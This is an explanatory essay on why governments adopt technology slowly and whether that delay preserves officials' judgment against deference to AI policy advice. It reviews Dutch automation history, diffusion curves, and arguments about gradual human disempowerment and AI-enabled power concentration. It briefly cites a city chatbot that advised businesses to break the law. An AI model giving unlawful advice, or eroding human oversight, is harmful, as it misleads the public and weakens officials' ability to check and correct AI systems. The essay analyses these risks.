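# Slow technology adoption in government and the pressure to defer to AI advice

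## What slow adoption is and how it could protect human judgment

Slow technology adoption in government is the tendency of ministries and agencies to adopt new tools later than private firms do. Most of the evidence for it comes from the United States and the United Kingdom. The usual explanations are procurement rules (which govern how public bodies buy goods and services), old computer systems, caution about risk, career incentives and memories of failed IT projects. The subject matters more now that AI systems give advice on policy as well as process forms. If officials come to follow that advice without judging it for themselves, anything that delays its arrival in government also keeps people making the decisions for longer. There is disagreement about how much longer, and about whether any room for human judgment remains at the end.

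A finance ministry might have to decide how fast to withdraw a fuel subsidy. An AI system recommends two cuts over eighteen months, based on a forecast of prices, household budgets and tax receipts. The ministry's economists can check some of the inputs and rerun parts of the arithmetic, but they cannot check the whole forecast because it rests on more interactions than their own models contain and the minister wants an answer in three weeks. Two neighbouring governments have already followed advice from similar systems. The ministry could accept or reject the recommendation. It could also find that it has no approved way to use the system for such a decision, and fall back on its own staff. Slow approval would then have preserved human judgment without anyone having chosen it.

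The ministry is invented, and not all real governments adopt technology as slowly. In September 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Thirty-two specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the cabinet and present recommendations. In April the government had announced a target of moving half of its sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions without human intervention, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they do this. These are official statements of intent, and they give no figures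 on how often ministers follow the advisers.

### Adoption, use and deference

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) defines adoption as the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider process by which its use spreads, often with changes to organisations, norms and laws. It can lag adoption by decades. The essay gives the example of electric power, whose gains hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains arrived only once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines. The essay makes a similar point about generative AI, which 40% of US adults had used by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old for this field, but people often try a tool without coming to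 rely on it.

Adoption in government can be institutional or individual. Institutional adoption means that an agency buys and approves a technology and builds it into its procedures. Individual use means that an official uses an AI tool in their own work, with or without approval. This is unapproved use if the employer has neither provided nor authorised the tool. An economist at the finance ministry who pastes a draft into a chatbot on her own phone has adopted AI, even though her ministry has not. The lag, which is the time by which government trails private firms in reaching a given level of adoption, can therefore look long or short depending on which kind of adoption one counts.

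Discretion is an official's freedom to decide a case or a policy by their own judgment. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) traces the idea to the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who in 1969 defined it as the freedom to choose among possible courses of action and inaction. Deference here means following AI advice without independently judging whether it is right. An official can have full formal discretion and still defer every time. An official can also use AI without deferring to it, for example by having it summarise four hundred consultation responses, reading a sample of them herself and then making up her own mind.

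There is a case for protecting officials' discretion even if they are no cleverer than software. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) points out that written instructions cannot cover every case, so somebody has to interpret them. Civil servants also differ in moral outlook, which leads them to correct one another, question instructions and occasionally blow the whistle. Widespread use of the same AI system could reduce that variety. The paper also treats some bureaucratic slowness as useful in itself, because it keeps policy steady across elections and restrains governments that overcorrect. The argument is theoretical and does not measure how much the variety improves decisions, and officials have also done a good deal with their discretion that few people would want repeated.

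### How software moved discretion before AI

Until the 1960s, officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department decided applications largely as they saw fit. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes staff who estimated the incomes of shopkeepers with poor accounts, telephoned students to ask how they were getting on, and awarded a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such staff street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties.

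The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step pushed it to standardise the step before. A printed letter needs fixed categories of outcome, those categories need fixed criteria, and the criteria determine which facts to collect. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. This is very close to deference in the sense above. A new law in 1986 specified the assessment in great detail. From then on clerks typed in forms, the software produced the decision, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected. After a reorganisation around 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear as well.

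Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer, then a prosecutor, then a judge could each weigh the circumstances of a speeding offence. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency sends a fixed fine. A prosecutor could once reduce the fine if a driver proved that a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not permit this.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that in both cases discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn statutes into decision rules. These people choose which definition to use, how to make a vague term precise and which databases to link, and their choices work as policy. The student-grants software, for example, applied a reading of the travel-expense rules that the administrative court did not accept. The systems also kept the personal prejudices of the official handling the file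 out of decisions, and research on comparable agencies found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them.

The shift went further in the years that followed. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that computers decide about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns each year, and that they made 77% of child-benefit decisions in 2014. They also report findings that partly contradict the original thesis. Inspectors who worked with enforcement software behaved strategically to preserve their discretion, and a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar concluded that front-line discretion survived but was hidden behind the system. Ministers and senior managers also keep formal control over what the engineers build. Goldsmith and Yang review the wider literature and find evidence that software reduces discretion in some tasks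 and strengthens it in others.

AI advice therefore enters governments where software has already replaced some human judgment. Earlier software mostly left alone decisions that require officials to weigh competing interests. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to agencies that handle thousands of similar cases, and they observe that laws with an if/then form translate easily into code, while laws that only list the interests an official must weigh do not. The fuel subsidy decision requires this kind of weighing. An AI system that can read the file, weigh competing aims and draft a recommendation can work without if/then rules, which opens ministerial policy work to the same pressure.

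The Dutch grants system took about thirty years to go from its first computers to a design in which no official handled ordinary cases. That was slow by commercial standards, but it did not keep officials involved in those cases. One agency's experience cannot show what will happen elsewhere, but it is a reason to ask whether slow adoption changes an outcome or only delays it.

### Late, slow or limited

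Economists often draw the spread of a technology as an S: few users at first, then a rapid rise, then a levelling off. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a curve of this kind, the logistic, to the spread of hybrid seed across American farming districts. One way to write it is:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share of users, or of decisions, that the technology has reached by year t. K is the ceiling, which A approaches over time as the exponential term shrinks towards zero. The speed, r, sets how steeply the curve climbs, and t0 is the midpoint, the year in which the exponent is zero and A equals K/2. The constant e is about 2.718.

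Real places differ on all three numbers. Griliches reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage under hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. The share levelled off near 100% in most of the Corn Belt, but at roughly 30 to 60% in western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and erratic. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimated the spread of 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. Poor countries came to adopt new technologies with less and less delay relative to rich ones, yet the gap in how intensively they used them widened. Countries can therefore catch up on when they adopt a technology without catching up on how much they use it. The comparison is between countries, so it is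 not direct evidence about ministries and firms.

Friction in government can affect any of the three numbers. A two-year tender pushes t0 back. An old database that each office must replace separately lowers r. A law that requires a named official to make the decision and give their own reasons may lower K. To study the effect on human judgment, A(t) has to be the share of decisions in which people defer to AI advice, because the share of offices that own the software could level off at a quite different value. A temporary delay is slowness that makes deference arrive later without changing its final extent. A lasting limit is a rule or practice that lowers the final extent, which happens only if it lowers K.

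In an invented example, firms and government both have a ceiling of 0.9 and a speed of 0.5 a year, so each takes about eight years to climb from 12% to 88% of the ceiling. Firms reach their midpoint in year 3 and government in year 8. In year 10, the exponent for government is −0.5 × (10 − 8) = −1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, government's share is 0.9 / 1.37, or about 0.66. The same calculation gives 0.87 for firms.

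| Illustrative case | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms (K = 0.9, r = 0.5, t0 = 3) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Government, later (K = 0.9, r = 0.5, t0 = 8) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Government, later and slower (K = 0.9, r = 0.25, t0 = 8) | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Government, later with a lower ceiling (K = 0.4, r = 0.5, t0 = 8) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

By year 20, the five-year delay has almost no effect on the share of decisions in which people defer. Added up over the whole curve, though, it prevents deference in 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 years' worth of decisions. With a ceiling of 0.4, by contrast, people keep judging for themselves in six out of ten decisions for as long as the ceiling holds.

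These cases look alike in early figures. The government with a ceiling of 0.4 is at about 0.05 in year 4, and so is a government with a ceiling of 0.9 whose midpoint comes about a year and a half later, but the second government reaches 0.90 by year 20. Low AI use in ministries today is compatible with either outcome. Ceilings can also change. Griliches warned that the ceiling for hybrid corn would change as breeders produced better hybrids, and a ceiling caused by the current weaknesses of AI advice would presumably rise as the advice improved. A ceiling set by statute lasts until legislators change the statute or officials stop observing it.

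### Three views of what slowness does

One view is that slow adoption leaves lasting room for human judgment, so governments never come to defer much to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view. They expect diffusion to take decades and to stay slow where errors have serious consequences, and they expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations. Others hold that slowness only postpones deference, because governments that compete with faster rivals will defer just as much some years later. A third view is that delay leaves governments weaker and then rushed. On this view, officials who have had little practice in checking AI advice face a crisis and suddenly begin to defer much more.

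The disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can at least partly answer. The first is how far governments trail private firms in adopting technology, and by what measure. The second is whether the causes of the lag will last, or whether budgets, new software and a younger workforce will gradually remove them. The third is whether AI advice needs formal adoption at all, since any official with a phone can ask for it. The fourth is whether officials still follow slow procedures when a minister wants an answer within days.

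## The case that slow adoption leaves lasting room for human judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the fullest case for this view, but it deals with AI in general, leaves out military uses and gives only a few paragraphs to the public sector's own use of AI. It does not extend its argument to policy advice in government. Its account of slow diffusion can explain why deference might come late. A lasting limit on deference also requires people to stay in control once AI has spread, and the essay argues for that separately.

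### Why the spread could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products people can use. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory can improve a model within months while the organisations that might use it take many years to change.

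Developers also learn what a product gets wrong by watching people use it, which is slow where mistakes could be harmful. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of better technology, more realistic driving and better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Economic policy is more like driving. The essay lists it among the fields where new knowledge may require experiments on people, which societies rightly ration. The finance ministry with the fuel subsidy could only find out whether an AI forecast was right by making the cuts and waiting.

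For decisions about individuals, the essay draws on a list of about 50 uses of "predictive optimization" that the authors had compiled with colleagues. In predictive optimization, an institution predicts what a person will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and uses the prediction to decide how to treat them. Most of the uses relied on regression and other statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex machine learning was rare, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. The authors attribute much of this lag to safety, because it is hard to test a complicated model for every situation it will meet.

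Their example of what can go wrong is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the American hospital software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so during testing the model was using information that depended on the diagnosis it was meant to predict.

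Both examples are also evidence against the idea that slow adoption protects human judgment. The title of the outside study that exposed the sepsis tool's flaws describes the tool as "widely implemented", so caution had not kept it out of hospitals. The 50 uses of prediction had also spread, though with simple methods. That spread matters more for human judgment than the age of the statistics, because a caseworker can follow a regression score as uncritically as a chatbot's advice.

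Organisations are slow to change even where safety is not at stake. The essay takes its example of electric power from *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. The wait lasted forty years because owners had to redesign their factories and also change how they organised work, controlled processes, and hired and trained staff. Nobody could tell from the technology which arrangement was right, so industries had to find it by experiment.

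Software firms may be going through something similar. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) divides a software project into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something its makers understand well enough to answer for. Coding agents have sped up the writing, but that was perhaps a third of the work, and the rest has if anything grown. In the same way, AI can draft the options for a paper on the fuel subsidy in minutes, but somebody still has to establish what the minister wants, settle other departments' objections and defend the result in parliament. If those steps take most of the time, a ministry gains little from a faster draft, and its officials still do much of the work that calls for judgment.

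### Why people might stay in control afterwards

Narayanan and Kapoor think that few important tasks resemble chess, where a person working with a computer can hardly do better than follow it. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections than trained people, especially teams with simple software. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance and that good human forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy.

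This prediction matters more for policy advice than the history of electrification does. If AI forecasts are only slightly better than those of a competent team, a ministry loses little by overruling them and has no strong reason to defer, however easy the software is to buy. Deference would then stay limited for reasons unrelated to how slowly government adopts technology. If AI instead comes to far outperform people at policy, as it does at chess, officials who insist on their own judgment will make worse decisions and come under pressure to stop.

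The essay makes a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. It discounts tests in which participants donated a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give willingly. Even if the prediction is correct, it offers a ministry little reassurance, because an economist who accepts a mistaken forecast isn't sacrificing her own interests. She may find the argument convincing and be glad to save the time.

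Control, as the paper uses the term, also differs from discretion. The paper favours audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions. It is sceptical of requiring a person to approve every AI decision, because in most settings that person ends up approving decisions without scrutiny or the arrangement loses out to a less safe competitor. Suppose a ministry let an AI system settle ten thousand grant applications, audited a sample every quarter and could switch the system off. The ministry would have a good deal of control in the paper's sense, but its officials would be deferring to the AI in nearly every case. The paper's argument could be right about control and still leave little room for case-by-case judgment.

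### Dependability, reasons and the power to refuse

Public administration offers arguments that the essay leaves out. A shop can change its prices overnight or try a new policy on half its customers, and anyone who dislikes it can go elsewhere. People cannot switch to another tax office. They plan their retirement around its rules, and they reasonably expect it to treat similar cases alike and to give reasons they can contest. Consultation, written explanations and appeals all take time. On this argument, the slowness comes from safeguards worth having, and it would be a mistake to judge a ministry by how quickly it adopts what firms adopt.

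These duties could set a lasting limit because they do not fade as a technology becomes familiar. An official who cannot say why an AI system recommended two subsidy cuts has no reason to offer the people who will pay more for fuel. If a supplier replaces its model every few months, it is harder to treat this year's applicants the same as last year's. But equal treatment does not always favour human judgment. The Dutch student-grants officials who awarded money largely as they saw fit were less consistent than the software that replaced them. An AI system that explains its advice clearly might also satisfy a duty to give reasons without the official adding anything. A later section considers whether legal duties hold when ministers are in a hurry.

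Another argument is that the people who carry out orders can resist them. A ruler who wants to punish opponents through the tax system needs staff to pick the files, draft the letters and move the money, and any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same evening. The refusals did not stop the order, but they made its nature plain to the public, and within two weeks the administration had appointed another special prosecutor.

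Those men were political appointees, and one episode cannot establish how often refusal works. But if software did the drafting, selecting and paying, fewer people would be in a position to object, and slow adoption keeps those people in their posts. Slow adoption protects the public only if they read what they sign, so an official who has come to defer to AI advice is a weak check. Officials can also use the same power to obstruct an elected government that is acting lawfully, and voters may object to that.

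Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow adoption but do not favor slow government, so using their forecast to defend slow ministries leaves out their own view. Their essay describes the administrative state as overly cautious in its approach to AI risks and borrows the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's phrase "procedure fetish". They warn against haste, citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, but they also fear that slow agencies will lose basic functions to less accountable private firms. People already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare rules, where governments offer little of their own. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argued in May 2026 that decades of added procedure and veto points had weakened the US federal government. One result, they wrote, is that unilateral executive action comes to look like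 the way out.

### Objections and the authors' replies

If organisations eventually solve the problems that hold AI back, slow diffusion is only a temporary delay, even if it lasts decades. Narayanan largely accepts this in the keynote. He lists the barriers as reliability, links to existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation, and he expects people to overcome them gradually over a couple of decades. He does not rely on slowness to keep people in charge after that. He says that will take policy and politics, and he does not guarantee it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the September 2025 follow-up, likewise describes the normal-technology view as a prescription as much as a prediction. Lasting room for human judgment is therefore partly a recommendation, which governments could decline.

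The comparison with factories also has an obvious weakness, since advice in a chat window requires no new building and an official can ask for it immediately. The guide responds that "deployment is not diffusion," because diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The guide concedes that instant access probably makes diffusion slightly faster.

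Those figures are now old. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of comparison because computers were once expensive and because counting users ignores how much they use the product. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, also argues that people are adopting the tools in an entirely ordinary way.

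Hours of use are a good guide to AI's effect on productivity but a poor guide to how much officials defer to it. A minister who asks a chatbot about a subsidy the night before cabinet meets, and does what it recommends, adds only a few minutes to the national total. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to granting this point in a May 2026 essay replying to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepts that economic effects will be slow but thinks AI's risks are exceptional. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. An official acting alone doesn't have to wait either, so this objection seems to me the hardest for them to meet.

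Other critics think the whole timetable is wrong. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, expects in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years and surpass any estimate of its limits. theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute comes down to whether AI can eventually match every human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that the main obstacles lie outside the software, in institutions and in the time real-world evidence takes to arrive, so a system cannot remove them by redesigning itself. They also admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

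### The forecasts in late 2026

AI capabilities have advanced faster than some of the authors' remarks suggested. In the July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics and called his explanations hypotheses. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. That is hard to reconcile with "nowhere close". It is less damaging to the keynote's claim that AI does best where a result can be checked, because a computer can check a proof line by line but can't do the same for a recommendation to cut a fuel subsidy in two steps.

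Agents also work for longer without help. In May, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to examine Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticised the lack of evidence about human help and copied code, but still counted the experiment towards mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human involvement.

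None of this directly refutes the forecast of slow diffusion, which is meant to hold even if capabilities advance quickly. Narayanan's best recent evidence for it concerns reliability. He reports that in tests of models three leading companies had released over roughly two years, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The tests measured, among other things, whether an agent gives the same result each time and whether it can tell when it has failed. An agent with 70% accuracy might handle the same seven tasks in ten every time, in which case an office could safely give it those seven. But if it might fail at random on any of the ten, somebody has to check them all.

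From this he concludes that for now an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without people. This is a serious obstacle to replacing a benefits office with AI, but not to using AI to advise a minister, because the minister still takes the decision. Her involvement satisfies the rule whether she weighs the advice or merely signs off on it.

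## The case that slow adoption only postpones deference to AI

A finance ministry that takes ten years to approve an AI adviser will still end up with one. People who think slow adoption only postpones deference believe the ministry is under pressure to defer throughout those years, and that the pressure continues after the old computers and procurement obstacles are gone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of where this pressure might come from. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. They also published the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for defending a view rather than reporting experiments.

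### Why states might replace their officials

The paper starts from the claim that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." If AI did most of the work, that protection would weaken.

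Kulveit and colleagues describe three pressures on states to let this happen. The first is rivalry, because a country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind one that gives more power to AI. The second is the cost and speed of administration. Software works around the clock, applies a policy the same way every time and may in the long run be cheaper than staff. The third is rulers' desire for control. Officials build their own power bases, take bribes and sometimes refuse orders on grounds of conscience, and an AI system would do none of these things if rulers could control it. Any one of these pressures could be enough, since a country without serious rivals still has to balance its budget, and a rich country's president may still distrust the civil service.

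The authors expect politicians to keep their formal powers while turning to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Their argument covers whole states and does not single out slow ministries. Applied to advice in a government that adopts late, it has five steps:

1. AI advice becomes better than the advice officials can produce on their own.
2. Governments that ignore it do visibly worse.
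3. Rivals, voters or rulers punish those who do worse.
4. This pressure outlasts the causes of delay.
5. Slow governments therefore come to defer later than others, but they still come to defer.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny the first premise for political forecasting, where they think good human teams are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. But a weaker premise would be enough. Sharma, McCain and colleagues argue in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. The ministry with the fuel subsidy would then be competing with a neighbour whose economists use a good AI adviser, and the argument requires only that those economists do better than economists without one.

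Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, defended the premise in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said some people already forecast social and political events better than others, so skill matters, and AI could have much more of it. That shows it is possible to forecast better than the average official, but not that it is possible to do much better than the best human teams. Shulman also pointed out that good advice is little use to people who can't tell that it is good. An official deciding how to regulate OpenAI would have reason to doubt a recommendation from ChatGPT that favored OpenAI.

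### Why competition presses less on governments than on firms

According to the paper's summary, decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be displaced by those who do not. This is a fair description of many markets. A firm that ignores a better method loses customers and then money, and may close. Investors can move their capital or replace the managers, and newcomers can enter. An industry can therefore modernise even if none of its existing firms changes, because newcomers replace the old-fashioned ones.

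Almost none of this happens to governments. Their revenue comes from taxes, which people have to pay whether or not the service is good, and nobody can set up a competing finance ministry. States very rarely cease to exist, and when a prime minister merges or renames a failing department, much of the staff usually carries on with the same work. Because these institutions would survive without changing, change has to come from inside them.

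Poor policy is also hard to detect. Suppose that following AI advice would add 0.2 percentage points to a country's annual growth, and that growth varies from year to year by about 2 points (one standard deviation) for unrelated reasons. Averaged over a four-year term, the unrelated variation still has a standard deviation of 2/√4 = 1 point, five times the effect of the advice. It would take 400 years of data to reduce that to 0.1 points, when the effect would begin to stand out. The numbers are invented, but real finance ministries face the same difficulty, and oil prices, wars and elections make it worse.

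Shulman accepts much of this. He said that political outcomes are hard to assess and that voters blame governments for the wrong things, such as natural disasters. He also said that politicians exploit this confusion by causing failures that the public will blame on someone else. He hopes that voters will have AI advisers too, and that even 5% of them voting on better information could swing elections. That may happen, but voters would have to trust AI themselves before they punished slow governments.

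### How pressure could work without any state collapsing

Governments do copy each other. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of two hundred years of technology adoption, found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states, and it links this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. This is good evidence that rivalry changes what governments do even when it doesn't destroy the slow adopters. But the evidence concerns the midpoint or speed of the S-curve and doesn't show whether rivalry raises the ceiling. The finding also suggests that the pressure would weaken if power became concentrated in the United States and China.

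Fear of being blamed at elections could push leaders to follow AI advice even where nobody can measure results. In Shulman's example, a trusted AI system's advice is public, and everyone knows it is the best estimate available. A leader who goes against it looks much worse if things then go wrong, while a leader who follows it can cite it in her defence. Suppose the minister makes one large cut to the fuel subsidy after a public AI system has recommended two smaller ones, and drivers block the motorways. The opposition will quote the recommendation at her whether or not two cuts would have prevented the protests. Following the advice would have been a defensive decision, meaning one made to protect herself from blame. Blame can support the third premise even if the second is weak, because it requires one bad outcome and a published warning rather than centuries of growth figures.

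Investors sometimes react faster than voters. In September 2022 the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts without the usual forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, its independent fiscal watchdog. Bond prices fell sharply within days, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation within four weeks. Investors also disliked the tax cuts, so the missing forecast explains only part of the reaction. But the episode shows that a government can quickly face consequences for setting aside advice that others trust.

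Orders from above may matter most. The Dutch student-grants department faced no competitor or threat of closure, yet legislation and reorganisation were enough to remove its officials from ordinary cases. Ministers in the United Arab Emirates face similar pressure because their government assesses them partly on how fast they introduce AI. A treasury that cuts a department's staff budget each year can produce the same effect without mentioning AI.

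### Whether the pressure lasts, and whether use becomes deference

The fourth premise distinguishes a temporary delay from a lasting limit. Old computers eventually break and suspicious managers retire, but rivalry and tight budgets persist. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states could require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue or restrict what AI systems may do, but they expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. Each measure requires giving up something valuable, and the incentive to get around it grows with the size of the sacrifice. If only some countries hold back, the strongest economies may end up in the states whose people have lost the most power. The paper cites a 2024 study of competition between states by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory."

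Competition between states does not always eliminate inefficient practices. Several countries have kept jury trials for centuries, although a judge sitting alone is quicker and cheaper. Some have narrowed the range of cases that juries hear, but juries presumably survived because their disadvantages were small next to everything else that decides whether a state prospers. A rule that officials must reach their own judgment could survive for the same reason if its disadvantages were also small. It would be harder to keep if AI advice became far better than human advice.

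Even lasting pressure to use AI might not be pressure to defer to it. A ministry could take the advice and still check it, provided the checking does more good than harm. Officials might, for example, catch half of an AI system's mistakes but also wrongly overturn 5% of its good recommendations. If the system is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, they correct 10 and spoil 4, a net gain of 6. If it is wrong in only 4 cases, they correct 2 and spoil about 5, so the review makes matters worse even though the officials are just as skilled. With these figures, review does more harm than good once the system's error rate falls below about 9%.

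In this way, better advice could turn the use of AI into deference to it, even without pressure from an enemy or an election. The calculation also shows how officials might avoid deference. They could get better at finding mistakes, perhaps with help from a second AI system, or review only the cases in which the first system's confidence is lowest. But the calculation assumes that somebody can eventually tell a mistake from a good recommendation, which nobody can do in much of policy.

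### Deliberation as a cost

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, takes the postponement argument further. Using theory and a simple simulation, Sahoo imagines governments around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, less visible dangers. Sahoo expects AI systems that select information to hold attention to make this habit much worse. In this scenario, governments move from one emergency to the next, and human deliberation begins to look like a bottleneck, so institutions cut it to save time. Their staff then get less practice, become less able to challenge the AI's recommendations, and delegate more.

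The model tracks C, an institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations, from year to year:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

In Sahoo's model, an office that makes every decision without human deliberation and lets its skills go unused loses 17% of its capacity each year and has about 16% left after ten years. One that makes half its decisions this way and keeps its staff in practice loses 4% a year and has about two thirds left. In the simulations, capacity falls past a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as formal registers for contesting AI decisions, extend this to between 25 and 35 years. Sahoo concludes that these safeguards delay the outcome but don't prevent it.

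The conclusion follows from Sahoo's equation, in which nothing can raise capacity, so any constant amount of delegation eventually takes it to zero. But real institutions hire, train and sometimes rebuild. The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of all federal spending to about 52%. The federal government spent roughly $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion cannot have been 86% of it. Sahoo acknowledges that the model assumes smooth change, that its parameters are uncertain and that the case study covers only one country.

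Sahoo proposes deliberate slowness as a remedy. Constitutions would protect the budgets of long-term institutions, and people would have to deliberate on the most important choices even where AI could decide faster, because the ability to deliberate fades without use. A state would have to choose this kind of slowness and keep paying for it. An old database that happens to delay a ministry's AI project gives officials no such protection once somebody replaces the database.

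### Critics and replies

Tom Davidson studies how small groups could use AI to seize power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he questions how strong the competition is. A few countries and a few companies lead in AI, so only dozens of people would need to agree on restraint. They deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and truthful AI advisers could warn them where they were heading. Davidson therefore thinks that if AI systems do what people want, a small elite gaining power is much more likely than everybody losing it.

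A president who kept control of a government's AI systems would still be exercising judgment, but most officials, such as the economists in the finance ministry, would not. Davidson expects little human decision-making to survive, and he does not regret this. He writes that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Who's in Charge?* also argues that deference is not harmful in itself, and that the harm depends on whether deference gives people a distorted view of reality or value judgments that are not really their own.

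Kulveit replied in the comments that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the monarch, who once had a large say in how to raise and spend it and now has practically none. AI systems that serve an institution could likewise leave presidents and ministers signing papers with little real power. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders who want to cooperate still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and that some may accept losing control after a century in exchange for wealth and power until then.

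Another commenter defended the paper by asking why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. This is a good reply to Davidson's hope that truthful AI would rescue them, but it also weakens the third premise. If leaders can ignore good human advice for years and stay in office, they may be able to ignore good AI advice too.

The most systematic published criticism comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main driver of history and include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Institutions also differ, so Jedlička expects the European Union, China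 and the United States to follow separate paths rather than arrive together at the same loss of human control.

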